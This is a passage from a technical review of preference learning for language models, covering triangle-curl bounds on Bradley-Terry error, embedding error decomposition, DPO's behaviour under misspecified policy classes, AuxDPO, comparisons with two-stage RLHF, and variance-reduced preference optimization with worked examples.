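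In the example, the curl from A to B to C and back to A is 0.201 + 2.944 − 0.405 = 2.74, which is large even though the preferences are transitive.

The triangle-curl, I(f\*), is the average squared curl over three responses that the policy generates independently. With equal sampling, the three responses are all different 22% of the time, so the triangle-curl is 0.22 × 2.74², or about 1.67. With sampling rates of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, it is only 0.22, because C is rarely sampled. Its size therefore depends on the sampling as well as the preferences, although Wills and colleagues describe it as a property of the preferences alone. Whether it is zero does depend only on the preferences, provided every response has some probability.

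### Bounds on the loss that remains

The excess risk of a reward is its expected cross-entropy minus the lowest value that any predictor could reach, including one that looks at both responses together. Wills and colleagues bound the smallest excess risk within a family S of scores. They write s\*(x, y) for the average log-odds of y against a response from the policy, and Δ_s for the difference between two scores. The upper bound is

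smallest excess risk ≤ (1/8) min E[(Δ_s − Δ_s\*)²] + (1/24) I(f\*),

where the minimum is over the scores in S.

The loss for one pair, as a function of the score gap, has second derivative σ(1 − σ), which is at most 1/4. A score gap that differs from the true log-odds by e therefore raises the pair's expected loss by at most e²/8. The score s\* approximates the log-odds with the smallest mean squared error, which is exactly I(f\*)/3, and dividing by 8 gives the factor 1/24 in the bound. The first term of the bound covers the additional error when S does not contain s\*.

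The argument assumes that the policy generates both responses independently. It also requires the squared log-odds to have a finite average, which rules out pairs on which everyone agrees.

The lower bound needs a further assumption. If all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the second derivative is at least δ², and

(δ²/6) I(f\*) ≤ smallest excess risk.

For the example with equal sampling and a free score for each answer, the upper bound is about 0.07. The excess risk of the best fit is 0.039, on top of a minimum loss of 0.578. Because one of the true probabilities is 0.95, δ must be below 0.05, and the lower bound is only 0.0007. This lower bound proves that some error must remain, but it is a poor guide to the size of that error.

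With unequal sampling, the actual excess risk falls to about 0.0045, even though the fit is wrong by 0.19 on both pairs that contain C. A fit with low loss on the reference policy's responses can therefore still be inaccurate on pairs that the policy rarely produces. Those pairs will matter if training makes the responses in them more common.

### Why a larger network does not help

Wills and colleagues apply the upper bound to ReLU neural networks. If s\* is reasonably smooth, the first term shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The triangle-curl term stays the same, because a larger network still gives each response a single number. Only a model that takes both responses as input together, such as a general preference model, can remove this error.

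The theorem is less useful for deciding how large a network a developer needs. The first term shrinks like (L₀N₀)^(−4α/d), where L₀ and N₀ set the depth and width, d is the number of inputs and α, at most 1, measures smoothness. LLaMA 7B's internal representation has 4,096 dimensions. With that many inputs, L₀N₀ would have to grow by a factor of at least 2¹⁰²⁴ to halve this term. Real networks may do far better on language, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

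Wills and colleagues do not estimate triangle-curl from data and leave that to future work. Data with only two responses per prompt, or one label per pair, would not be enough to estimate it.

### How the representation divides the error

The internal representation from which a reward model computes its score is called an embedding. Two responses with the same embedding must receive the same score. Dong and colleagues use this to split the excess risk exactly into two parts. Let p̃ be the average of p\* over all pairs that the embedding cannot distinguish. Then

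excess risk = E[KL(p\* ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ p_θ)].

The first part, the embedding loss, measures what is lost when different responses have the same embedding. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly a single score fits the averaged preferences that remain. Dong and colleagues attribute the agreement cost to combining the judgements of annotators who disagree, and they extend the split to DPO.

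Applied to the A, B, C example with equal sampling and the best scores for each embedding, the split gives these values:

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all three answers as the same | 0.116 | 0 | 0.116 |
| Treats A and B as the same | 0.044 | 0 | 0.044 |
| Distinguishes all three | 0 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

An embedding that merges A and B hides the conflict in the data, because it averages the probabilities 0.60 and 0.95 to 0.775, and a single score gap can fit that average exactly. Once the embedding separates A from B, the conflict shows, and all the remaining error counts as agreement cost.

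Dong and colleagues conclude that both the smallest and the largest embeddings can be suboptimal. Their experiments used synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot answers. As the embedding gained dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

The rise in the total needs another explanation, however. If a finer embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, any reward built on the coarser embedding is still available, so the total cannot go up with unlimited data and the best possible scores. In Dong and colleagues' introductory example, a cycle in which each preference has probability 2/3, moving from the coarse embedding to the fine one turns all the embedding loss into agreement cost and leaves the total unchanged. The increases in the experiments could come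 from imperfect fitting. In the DPO experiments, Dong and colleagues also kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group of indistinguishable responses, instead of finding the best scores for each embedding. With limited data, a richer embedding can also overfit, but more labels would reduce that problem.

Dong and colleagues also give lower bounds on the agreement cost. One weights the squared curl of each triple by the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among its three pairs. For the example, this bound is 0.0044, about six times the bound of Wills and colleagues. It applies only to rewards whose predicted probabilities are no further from 0.50 than p̃ on any pair. The best fit in the example violates this condition because it predicts 0.74 for A over C when the true probability is 0.60. Another of their bounds counts only majority cycles, so it is zero for the example.

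### Which comparisons the dataset contains

The choice of pairs also affects how well a reward learned from one dataset works on another. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with connectivity, which is low when two reward functions can agree closely on the compared pairs but differ on the responses used for testing. They trained four reward models of the same kind, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts.

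| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average reward gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

SHP, a collection of comparisons from Reddit, had the smallest reward gaps but beat the two datasets with low connectivity. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of other differences, such as the emphasis on safety in the two weaker ones. The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which gives each response a single score. Its labels therefore contain no cycles, and the accuracies measure agreement with its ranking rather than with people's choices.

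## What DPO estimates when the policy class cannot express the true reward

DPO can learn the wrong ranking even from data that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because it can fit only rewards implied by a policy in its class. Gopalan and colleagues study the case where the true reward is not one of these.

### The rewards a policy class can express

Suppose a policy π_θ has d adjustable parameters and equals the reference policy π_ref at θ = θ₀. Each θ implies a reward r_θ(x, y) = β log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and the set of these rewards is the policy-induced reward class. If there are m combinations of prompt and response, a reward function is a point in m-dimensional space, and the class is a surface of at most d dimensions in that space. For a language model, m is far larger than d, so most reward functions lie off the surface. The true reward r\* lies on it, up to a constant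 for each prompt, exactly when the policy class contains the policy proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r\*(x, y)/β).

With unlimited labels, DPO projects r\* onto this surface by finding the point that minimises the average divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities. Like any Bradley-Terry fit, it weights each pair by its frequency in the data, so when r\* lies off the surface, the point it finds depends on those frequencies.

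### Three responses and one parameter

In Gopalan and colleagues' smallest example, one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and produces A, B and C in the proportions e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 1. B is the best response, so training should make θ negative.

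Up to a constant, this policy implies rewards of s for A, −s for B and 0 for C, where s = βθ. The true rewards of A and B are both higher than that of C, so no value of s gives both gaps the right sign. Comparisons of A with C push s up, while the other comparisons push it down.

Gopalan and colleagues first use 50 comparisons of A with C and five of each other pair, then ten of each pair.

| | True value | DPO, 50 comparisons of A with C | DPO, equal counts |
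|---|---|---|---|
| s | none exists | 0.40 | −0.43 |
| Probability of A over B | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Probability of A over C | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability of B over C | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With β = 1, the unbalanced data lead to a policy that produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The best response, B, has become the least likely, and the average reward has fallen to 0.90. With equal counts, the probabilities are 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, and the average reward rises to 1.17.

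These results assume that the observed frequencies match the true preference probabilities, so more labels in the same proportions would not help. With five comparisons of each of the other pairs, DPO moves in the wrong direction once the data contain more than 18 comparisons of A with C. Reducing β makes the policy follow the wrong reward more closely. At β = 0.1, the policy DPO learns from the unbalanced data chooses A 98% of the time.

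If the reference policy generated both responses independently, the three pairs would be equally common and DPO would move in the right direction here. But equal counts do not guarantee this in general. For example, if the rewards are 10, 1 and 0 and the policy produces the responses in the proportions 1 : e^(−2θ) : e^θ, DPO with equal counts and β = 1 lowers the average reward from 3.67 to 3.63. The first response is far better than the others, but a preference probability close to 1 gives little information about how much better.

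### Two-stage training as a natural-gradient step

Two-stage training cannot reduce the average reward in this way if its reward model is accurate and the second stage finds the best policy in the class. The reference policy is in the class and its penalty is zero, so the policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty must have an average reward at least as high as the reference policy's.

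To find where two-stage training ends up, Gopalan and colleagues approximate its objective near the reference policy. They use two averages over the reference policy's responses:

g = E[r\*(x, y) ∇log π_θ₀(y | x)] and F = E[∇log π_θ₀(y | x) ∇log π_θ₀(y | x)ᵀ].

The vector g is the gradient of the average reward. F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the policy's probabilities. The objective is then approximately

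constant + gᵀ(θ − θ₀) − (β/2)(θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀),

and its maximum is at

θ = θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ g.

If F has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse replaces F⁻¹. This is a natural-gradient step. It follows the gradient of the reward, but F⁻¹ rescales the step so that its length reflects the change in the policy rather than in its parameters. In the example, the gradients of the three log-probabilities are 1, −1 and 0, so g = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3 and F = 2/3. The step is therefore −0.5/β, which is in the right direction regardless of the comparison counts.

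The analysis is local because it holds only when β is large enough for the penalty to keep the policy close to the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a large enough β makes the approximation as accurate as desired, but the theorem does not establish whether the values developers use are large enough. In the example, the approximation is good at β = 10 but gives only half the correct θ at β = 1.

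| β | DPO, unbalanced data | Natural-gradient step | Exact two-stage optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.050 | −0.053 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | −5.0 | −20 |

### How AuxDPO changes the fit

The natural-gradient step depends on the reward only through g. Adding an offset δ(x, y) to the reward therefore leaves the step unchanged as long as

E[δ(x, y) ∇log π_θ₀(y | x)] = 0.

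Two-stage training leads to the same policy, at least locally, for all rewards that differ by such an offset, but DPO may project these rewards to different points. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds the offsets to the fit as auxiliary variables.

In the example, the condition requires the offsets of A and B to be equal. The true rewards split into two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

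The policy can express the first part by setting θ = −0.5/β, and the offsets supply the second. Together they reproduce all three preference probabilities exactly, so the comparison counts no longer matter. The condition makes this θ the only solution, because equal offsets cannot change the gap between A and B. Without the condition, the offsets could fit every preference by themselves, and the data would not determine θ.

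For n records with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the AuxDPO loss is

−(1/n) Σ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) + δ_w − δ_l ) + λ ‖ (1/2n) Σ [ δ_w ∇log π_θ₀(y_w | x) + δ_l ∇log π_θ₀(y_l | x) ] ‖².

The first term is the DPO loss with the offsets added. The second penalises violations of the condition, with weight λ. Each record has its own two offsets, so there are 2n in total. Only θ enters the final policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO comes arbitrarily close to the two-stage solution when data is unlimited, the condition is enforced exactly and β is large enough.

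The practical version departs from this theory in two ways. First, the penalty averages over the responses in the dataset, while the condition averages over the reference policy's responses. In the unbalanced example, A and C each appear 55 times among the 120 responses, and B appears 10 times. Averaging over these responses would require 55δ_A = 10δ_B instead of δ_A = δ_B, and then every value of θ would allow a perfect fit. AuxDPO therefore needs responses from the reference policy, or weights that correct for the difference.

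The second problem is the number of parameters. The condition is a set of d equations, one for each parameter, in 2n unknown offsets. Gopalan and colleagues note that n is typically much smaller than d. In that case, if the gradients for different responses are linearly independent, the only solution is δ = 0, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, they apply the penalty within each batch and add a small term that keeps the offsets away from zero, so the offsets may satisfy the condition only approximately. When they train only a few parameters, they can enforce the condition exactly. AuxDPO outperformed DPO in their language-model tests, but possibly not for the reason given in the derivation.

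### When each route does better

The comparison so far has assumed that two-stage training has an accurate reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, also consider reward models that cannot represent the true reward. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences, unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and they judge each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

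| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Both reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum; two-stage training may not |
| Policy class does not | Two-stage training finds the best policy in the class; DPO may not | Either can do better |

The earlier one-parameter policy also gives an example of the lower left case if A and B both have reward 1 and C has reward 0. By symmetry, DPO stays at θ = 0 for every β, so C keeps its probability of 1/3. Two-stage training with β = 0.1 moves almost all the probability to either A or B, and C's probability falls below 0.0001.

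AuxDPO would not help in this example because the gradient g is zero at the reference policy, so the natural-gradient step is also zero. The exact two-stage optimum moves away from the reference policy only when β is below 1/3, where the local approximation fails. Gopalan and colleagues call the example degenerate because of its symmetry. Their own example shows that DPO can also make the policy worse.

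In the upper right case, Shi and colleagues keep the true rewards but restrict the reward model instead of the policy. The reward model can represent only the rewards s, −s and 0, while the policy can be any distribution. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so two-stage training stays at the reference policy. DPO finds the optimum.

If the reward and policy classes are both too small but can express the same rewards, DPO and two-stage training return the same policy. For example, a reward model restricted to s, −s and 0 would also give s = 0.40 on Gopalan and colleagues' unbalanced data, and two-stage training with their one-parameter policy would then have the same error as DPO. If the classes differ, the method with the larger class does not always do better. Shi and colleagues construct examples where DPO does better and others where two-stage training does, even when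 one class contains the other.

They also study online DPO, which collects new comparisons of responses from the current policy as training proceeds. This changes the weights of the projection, and online DPO can beat both other methods when the two classes match. But they construct a case where the policy class is too small and online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO.

Shi and colleagues argue that in practice the policy is more likely to be inadequate than a reward model of the same size. A language model generates a response one token, or piece of a word, at a time. To express a reward for whole responses, it must set each token's probability based on all the ways the reference policy might continue. A reward model only has to score the finished response. This favours two-stage training when the models are equally large, but developers often use a much smaller reward model. Shi and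 colleagues mention a 6-billion-parameter reward model used with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's scores as the true reward. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and worse when they trained only the last part of the reward model. Each experiment used three random seeds, so the results support the predicted direction but give little information about the size of the effect in current models.

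### How many labels each route needs

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the methods with limited data. They assume that the reward is linear in d_R features and that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to a constant for each prompt. They measure how far the learned policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the cost of the KL penalty, their bounds are proportional to

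√(d_R / n) for two-stage training and d_P / (βn) for DPO,

when both classes contain what they need. With 4,096 features in each class and β = 0.1, DPO has the smaller bound above roughly 410,000 comparisons, if we ignore the constants. A smaller β reduces the cost of the penalty but increases DPO's error. Setting β in proportion to √(d_P / n) balances the two and gives DPO a bound of √(d_P / n), so the method with fewer features then has the smaller bound.

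When the two methods use the same features, they fit the same rewards to the same labels and return the same policy, so these bounds do not prove a difference in performance. Shi and colleagues likewise find no difference in how much data the methods need in this setting.

When the reward class is wrong, Nika and colleagues' bound for two-stage training has an additional term that more data cannot remove. This term is twice the largest error of the best linear reward. DPO can avoid it because Nika and colleagues still assume that the policy class contains the optimal regularised policy. Recent guarantees for DPO-style methods can need a similar assumption. For example, *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy for every bounded reward. None of these results covers DPO in Gopalan and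 colleagues' example.

Shi and colleagues compare how much data reward modeling and DPO need when both the reward class and the policy class are adequate. In their example, a response has two tokens, and only k of the first token's d features affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but DPO cannot, because the first token's probability must also reflect the likely value of the second, which can depend on all d features. If the second token's weights are already known, the average squared error in the reward gaps is at most about k log d / n for the reward model and at least about d / n for DPO.

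The practical advantage may be small. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that a good reward model may need only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. If d = 4,096 and k is 5% of d, then k log d is about 1,700, and d is only 2.4 times as large, ignoring constant factors.

The reward model's bound also requires a search over sets of k features, which is impractical when d is large. A more practical method penalises the total size of the weights, but its bound is √(k log d / n). DPO's lower bound of d / n applies only when n is at least of order d², where it is smaller than √(k log d / n). The theorem therefore does not prove an advantage for the practical method. In the GPT-2 experiments, separate reward models did outperform DPO's implied rewards as the training set shrank from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000.

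## Using a known reference policy to reduce variance

DPO and separately trained reward models both estimate a best-fitting parameter θ̄ from a limited number of labels. Some of the error in the estimate comes from randomness in annotators' choices, and some comes from chance in which pairs of responses the dataset contains. When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, θ̄ is a compromise between pairs, so a dataset with unusually many comparisons of one kind shifts the estimate. A developer who knows the reference policy knows how often each pair should appear, and VRPO uses this to correct for an unrepresentative sample of pairs.

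*LLaDA 1.5* (2025) introduced a different method with the same name, variance-reduced preference optimization. That method reduces the noise in estimating how likely a diffusion language model is to produce a response, and does not address misspecified preferences.

### The three terms of the loss

VRPO needs an auxiliary preference model, p̂(x, y, y'), which estimates the true probability p\* that people prefer y to y'. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, it can look at both responses together. Let ℓ(θ; x, y, y', z) be the usual cross-entropy loss for one record. If the auxiliary model supplied the label, the average loss for the pair would be

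ℓ̂(θ; x, y, y') = −p̂ log p_θ − (1 − p̂) log(1 − p_θ),

with p̂ and p_θ both evaluated at (x, y, y'). VRPO minimises

(1/n) Σ { ℓ(θ; X, Y₁, Y₂, Z) − ℓ̂(θ; X, Y₁, Y₂) + E[ℓ̂(θ; X, Y, Y')] }.

The first term is the usual loss on the human label. VRPO subtracts the loss the auxiliary model predicts for the same pair, then adds the average predicted loss over fresh pairs Y and Y', which the reference policy generates independently for the same prompt. The fresh pairs don't need human labels.

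The two added terms cancel on average because the observed pair is itself drawn at random from the reference policy, so the predicted loss at that pair has the same expected value as the predicted loss over fresh pairs. This holds for every θ and for any auxiliary model, however inaccurate, provided its predictions do not depend on the record it is correcting. VRPO and the usual loss then have the same expected value at every θ, so they have the same θ̄.

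The formula simplifies. Subtracting the predicted loss from the actual loss leaves

ℓ − ℓ̂ = −(Z − p̂) [r_θ(X, Y₁) − r_θ(X, Y₂)].

A human label therefore affects the loss only through its difference from the auxiliary model's prediction. For example, suppose the fitted gap is 1 in favour of the first response, the annotator chose that response, and the auxiliary model had given that choice a probability of 0.60. The loss on the human label is 0.31, the expected loss under the auxiliary model is 0.71, and the difference is −0.40. VRPO trains the reward on artificial labels for fresh pairs and uses the human labels to correct the auxiliary model's errors.

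### Training in one stage or two

The one-stage and two-stage versions share their first three steps:

1. Obtain the reference policy. If the developer generated the responses, this is the model that wrote them, with the same sampling settings.
2. Train an auxiliary preference model, preferably on labels that the main fit will not use, or take an existing one.
3. For each record, generate K pairs of fresh responses to its prompt from the reference policy, and use the auxiliary model to predict the preference for each pair. The average over these K pairs replaces the exact expectation in the loss.

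In the one-stage version, the developer then gets the final policy by minimising the VRPO loss with DPO's log-ratio as the reward. In the two-stage version, which Ye and colleagues call VRPPO, the developer minimises the same loss over a separate reward model and then trains the policy with PPO as usual.

One-stage VRPO is less simple than DPO. DPO only evaluates the two responses in each record, while VRPO with K = 4 also generates eight new ones and evaluates all ten.

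### Where the variance comes from

Each record pulls the fitted parameters in some direction. At θ̄, the pull of one record under the usual loss is

s = (Z − p_θ̄) g, where g = ∇[r_θ(X, Y₁) − r_θ(X, Y₂)] at θ = θ̄.

The average pull over all possible records is zero, but in any finite dataset some pull remains, and it moves the estimate away from θ̄. With enough records, the covariance matrix of the estimate is approximately

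(1/n) H⁻¹ Var(s) H⁻¹,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss. VRPO leaves the expected loss unchanged, so it leaves H unchanged too, and any improvement must come from Var(s).

To split this variance, we can first fix the prompt and the pair. The only thing left to chance is the label, and the average pull is m = (p\* − p_θ̄) g. We can then let the pair vary for a fixed prompt, and finally let the prompt vary:

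Var(s) = E[p\*(1 − p\*) ggᵀ] + E[Var(m | X)] + Var(E[m | X]).

These terms measure label noise, pair variation and prompt variation. Label noise exists even if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Pair variation arises because the model is more wrong about some pairs than others. Prompt variation arises because prompts share parameters, but the best values for those parameters can differ from prompt to prompt.

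A model whose only weight is on length shows all three. Suppose half of the prompts ask for explanations, where people prefer a long answer to a short one 80% of the time, and half ask for facts, where they prefer the long answer 20% of the time. The reference policy writes long and short answers equally often. The best-fitting weight is zero, so the model predicts 0.50 for every pair. A pair with one long and one short answer pulls the weight by +0.30 on average if the prompt asks for an explanation and by −0.30 if it asks for a fact. Pairs whose answers are equally long do not pull it.

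Half of the pairs differ in length, so label noise is 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.080. For a given prompt, the average pull of a pair is equally likely to be 0.30 in size or zero, so the pair variation is 0.0225. The average over all pairs is +0.15 for an explanation and −0.15 for a fact, so the prompt variation is also 0.0225.

VRPO changes only the pair variation. With the exact average over fresh pairs, the pull of a record becomes

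(Z − p̂) g + E[(p̂ − p_θ̄) g | X],

where the expectation covers fresh pairs for the prompt. Its label noise and prompt variation are the same as before. Its pair variation is E[Var((p\* − p̂) g | X)], so the auxiliary model's error has replaced the Bradley-Terry model's error. If the auxiliary model is perfect, the pair variation disappears. In the length example, this reduces the variance by 18%.

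### The gain in the three-answer example

The earlier example with answers A, B and C has only one prompt, so the prompt doesn't vary. With equal sampling, the Bradley-Terry fit is wrong by 0.14 on every pair and puts B above A by 0.37.

The variance of the fitted gap between A and B is about 14.3/n. Label noise accounts for 13.0/n and pair variation for 1.3/n, so VRPO with a perfect auxiliary model and an exact average over fresh pairs reduces the variance by about 9%.

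| Share of the variance | A–B gap, equal sampling | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 91% | 64% |
| Pair variation, which VRPO can remove | 9% | 18% |
| Prompt variation | 0% | 18% |

With 1,000 records, the standard deviation of the A–B gap falls from 0.120 to 0.114. The developer could have achieved the same improvement by collecting about 10% more labels.

The fit still ranks B first, although 55% of people prefer A. The lower variance makes this ranking slightly more likely. With 100 records, the usual fit ranks A first in roughly 16% of datasets, and VRPO in roughly 15%. The auxiliary model is correct for every pair, but VRPO uses it only to estimate the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model more precisely.

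The gain also depends on how often the policy produces each response. If it produces A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time, VRPO reduces the variance of the A–B gap by only about 0.3%, because the fit is almost exact for the pair that makes up most of the data.

### The guarantee on estimation error and its conditions

Ye and colleagues prove that the reduction in variance carries over to the estimated parameters. When the reference policy is correct and the auxiliary model is accurate, VRPO's mean squared error around θ̄ is no larger than that of the usual estimator, up to terms that shrink faster than 1/n. The variance split shows that a strict improvement requires the Bradley-Terry model to be wrong and its errors to vary between pairs for the same prompt. Ye and colleagues also derive a bound on the learned policy's regret from the same improvement.

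The argument also requires three standard conditions: the best-fitting parameter is unique, the loss is smooth near it, and H is invertible. The approximation behind the 1/n rate works best when there are many more records than parameters. A reward that is linear in a few features can satisfy these conditions, but a language model with billions of weights cannot, so the theorem suggests but does not guarantee a benefit for full fine-tuning.

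An inaccurate auxiliary model can increase the variance. In the three-answer example, an auxiliary model that predicts 0.50 for every pair raises the variance of the A–B gap by about 9%. One that reverses every preference, a deliberately wrong choice that Ye and colleagues included in a simulation, raises it by about 62%. Neither model changes θ̄, the value on which the estimates centre.

An auxiliary Bradley-Terry model gives no benefit either. If p̂ equals the best-fitting Bradley-Terry probabilities, it has exactly the errors that VRPO is meant to remove, so the variance stays the same. To reduce variance, the auxiliary model has to capture something that the main model cannot.

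### Why a correct model leaves nothing to gain

If the Bradley-Terry model and the reward family are both correct, p_θ̄ equals p\* for every pair, and both pair variation and prompt variation are zero. All the variance then comes from label noise, which VRPO cannot reduce, and an imperfect auxiliary model can only add variance. Knowing the reference policy does not help here because θ̄ does not depend on how often each pair appears.

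A deterministic reference policy also leaves no pair variation. It always gives the same response to a prompt, so both responses in every record are identical and the comparison contains no information. In practice, a similar problem arises when the policy has very little randomness. Most of its pairs are nearly identical, so VRPO has little variation to remove.

VRPO improves the estimate of θ̄ most when the Bradley-Terry model is badly wrong, which is also when θ̄ describes people's preferences poorly. If three equally common responses form a cycle in which people prefer each response to the next with probability q, the best fit predicts 0.50 for every pair, and variation between pairs accounts for (2q − 1)² of the variance. This share is 16% when q is 0.7 and 64% when q is 0.9. But when q is 0.9, the fit is also wrong by 0.40 on every pair, and reducing the variance does not correct this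 error.

### The same idea in semi-supervised estimation

Statisticians had already studied this problem for data in which some records have labels and many more do not. *Efficient and Adaptive Linear Regression in Semi-Supervised Settings* (Chakrabortty and Cai, 2018) uses the unlabelled records to help estimate a linear regression. The resulting estimators are as precise as ordinary regression when the true relationship is linear and can be more precise when it is not.

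A straight line fitted to the curve y = x² shows why. The best line has a slope of 1 if x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, but 0.5 if x is spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. A small labelled sample with mostly low values of x therefore gives too small a slope, and comparing it with a large unlabelled sample reveals the imbalance. If the true relationship were a straight line, the slope would be the same wherever the data lay, and the unlabelled values would not help estimate it.

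In preference learning, x is a prompt with two responses, and y is the annotator's choice. The developer can sample as many unlabelled pairs from the reference policy as the budget allows.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar correction to compute confidence intervals with the help of machine-learning predictions. To estimate an average, the method takes the mean prediction over a large unlabelled sample and adds the mean prediction error from a small labelled one. For example, suppose a model predicts that 70% of people in a large sample support a policy, but among the people who were asked, support is 5 percentage points lower than predicted. The corrected estimate is 65%. VRPO applies the same correction to a loss function.

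VRPO generates fresh pairs only for prompts that already have a label, so it cannot reduce prompt variation. A developer with many unlabelled prompts of the same kind could extend VRPO by averaging the predicted loss over those prompts as well. With a perfect auxiliary model and enough prompts, only label noise would remain, and the reduction in the length example would rise from 18% to 36%.

With a perfect auxiliary model, though, the developer would not need human labels. Minimising the predicted loss over fresh pairs would give θ̄ without label noise. VRPO still uses human labels, despite their noise, to protect against the auxiliary model's errors. For example, if the auxiliary model overrates long answers, training on its predictions alone would pass this bias to the policy, while the human labels in VRPO correct it on average.

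### How many fresh pairs are enough

The variance results so far assume an exact average over fresh pairs, but a program has to use a finite number. Suppose the developer generates K pairs for each record and keeps them fixed throughout training. With a perfect auxiliary model, the pull of a record is then

(Z − p\*) g + (1/K) Σ (p\* − p_θ̄) g,

where the sum runs over the K fresh pairs. The observed pair no longer adds pair variation, but the fresh pairs do. Averaging K independent pairs divides this variation by K, so VRPO removes only a share 1 − 1/K of the pair variation.

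With K = 1, VRPO doesn't reduce the variance, because it replaces the randomness in which pair the annotator saw with equally large randomness in which pair the computer generated. In the three-answer example, K = 4 reduces the variance by 6.7% instead of 9%. This has the same effect as collecting about 7% more labels, but requires five times as many response evaluations per record as DPO.

Giving the correction a weight below 1 can reduce the variance further for the same K. If we multiply both added terms by w, they still cancel on average, and with a perfect auxiliary model the remaining pair variation is (1 − w)² + w²/K times its original size. The best weight is w = K/(K + 1), which removes a fraction K/(K + 1) of the pair variation.

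| Fresh pairs per record | Pair variation removed with full weight | Removed with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

When the auxiliary model is imperfect, the best weight also depends on its accuracy. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) chooses such a weight from the data for prediction-powered inference. The same approach would protect VRPO against a useless auxiliary model, because the weight would fall towards zero and leave the usual loss.

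Another solution is to generate new pairs each time the program returns to a record. Each record is then used with KE different pairs over E passes through the data. If training averages evenly over the passes, the share of pair variation removed rises to about 1 − 1/(KE), so even K = 1 would remove roughly two thirds of it over three passes.

This does not help when training makes only one pass over the data. In their simulation with film reviews, Ye and colleagues trained VRPO for one pass and DPO for three. VRPO therefore used only K fresh pairs per record, whether the program generated them in advance or during training. With K = 1 and full weight, VRPO should have no advantage over DPO under the variance argument, so any gain would need another explanation. An experiment that varied K and the number of passes separately would test whether VRPO's gains come from the mechanism in the theorem.

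### Training the auxiliary model on the same records

The two added terms cancel only if the auxiliary model treats the observed pair like any other pair from the reference policy. This condition can fail if the developer trains the auxiliary model on the same records, because a large network may memorise their labels.

In an extreme case, the auxiliary model predicts the recorded label exactly for every training pair and 0.50 for every other pair. The difference Z − p̂ is then zero for every record, so the human labels have no effect on the VRPO loss. The fresh pairs all have a predicted preference of 0.50, which pulls every reward gap towards zero, so one-stage VRPO would return the reference policy. An auxiliary model that predicted 0.50 for every pair would be less accurate on the training pairs but much less harmful, since the human labels would still move the estimate towards θ̄.

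Real networks memorise less completely, but the effect is similar. The differences Z − p̂ become too small, so the human labels correct too little of the auxiliary model's error on fresh pairs, and the rest passes into the reward. This error remains in large datasets if the auxiliary model keeps memorising as the dataset grows.

Sample splitting solves this problem. The developer divides the records into two halves, trains one auxiliary model on each, and applies each model only to the half it was not trained on. The developer then adds the two losses, so every label still contributes to the main fit. Records that share a prompt should all go into the same half, because otherwise a model may be applied to a response it was trained on. The drawback is that the developer must train two auxiliary models, each on only half the data. With five parts instead of two, each model trains on 80% of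 the data, but the developer must train five models.

An existing preference model avoids this drawback if its training data did not include the same records. That is hard to guarantee for popular public datasets, because many public preference models were trained on them. An existing model may also reflect the preferences of other annotators. This makes it less accurate and reduces the gain in precision, but it does not bias the estimate as long as the reference policy is correct.

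Splitting does not prevent the main model from overfitting, and VRPO can overfit more easily than DPO. Under the usual loss, a record's gradient shrinks once the model confidently predicts its label. Under VRPO, the human-label and subtracted terms combine to be linear in the reward gap, so their gradient keeps the same size, |Z − p̂|, however large the gap becomes. Only the terms from the fresh pairs can counteract it. If a flexible model can raise the gap for one observed pair without changing the gaps for the fresh pairs, the loss keeps falling as that gap grows and has no minimum. Early stopping or a penalty on large rewards would limit the problem.

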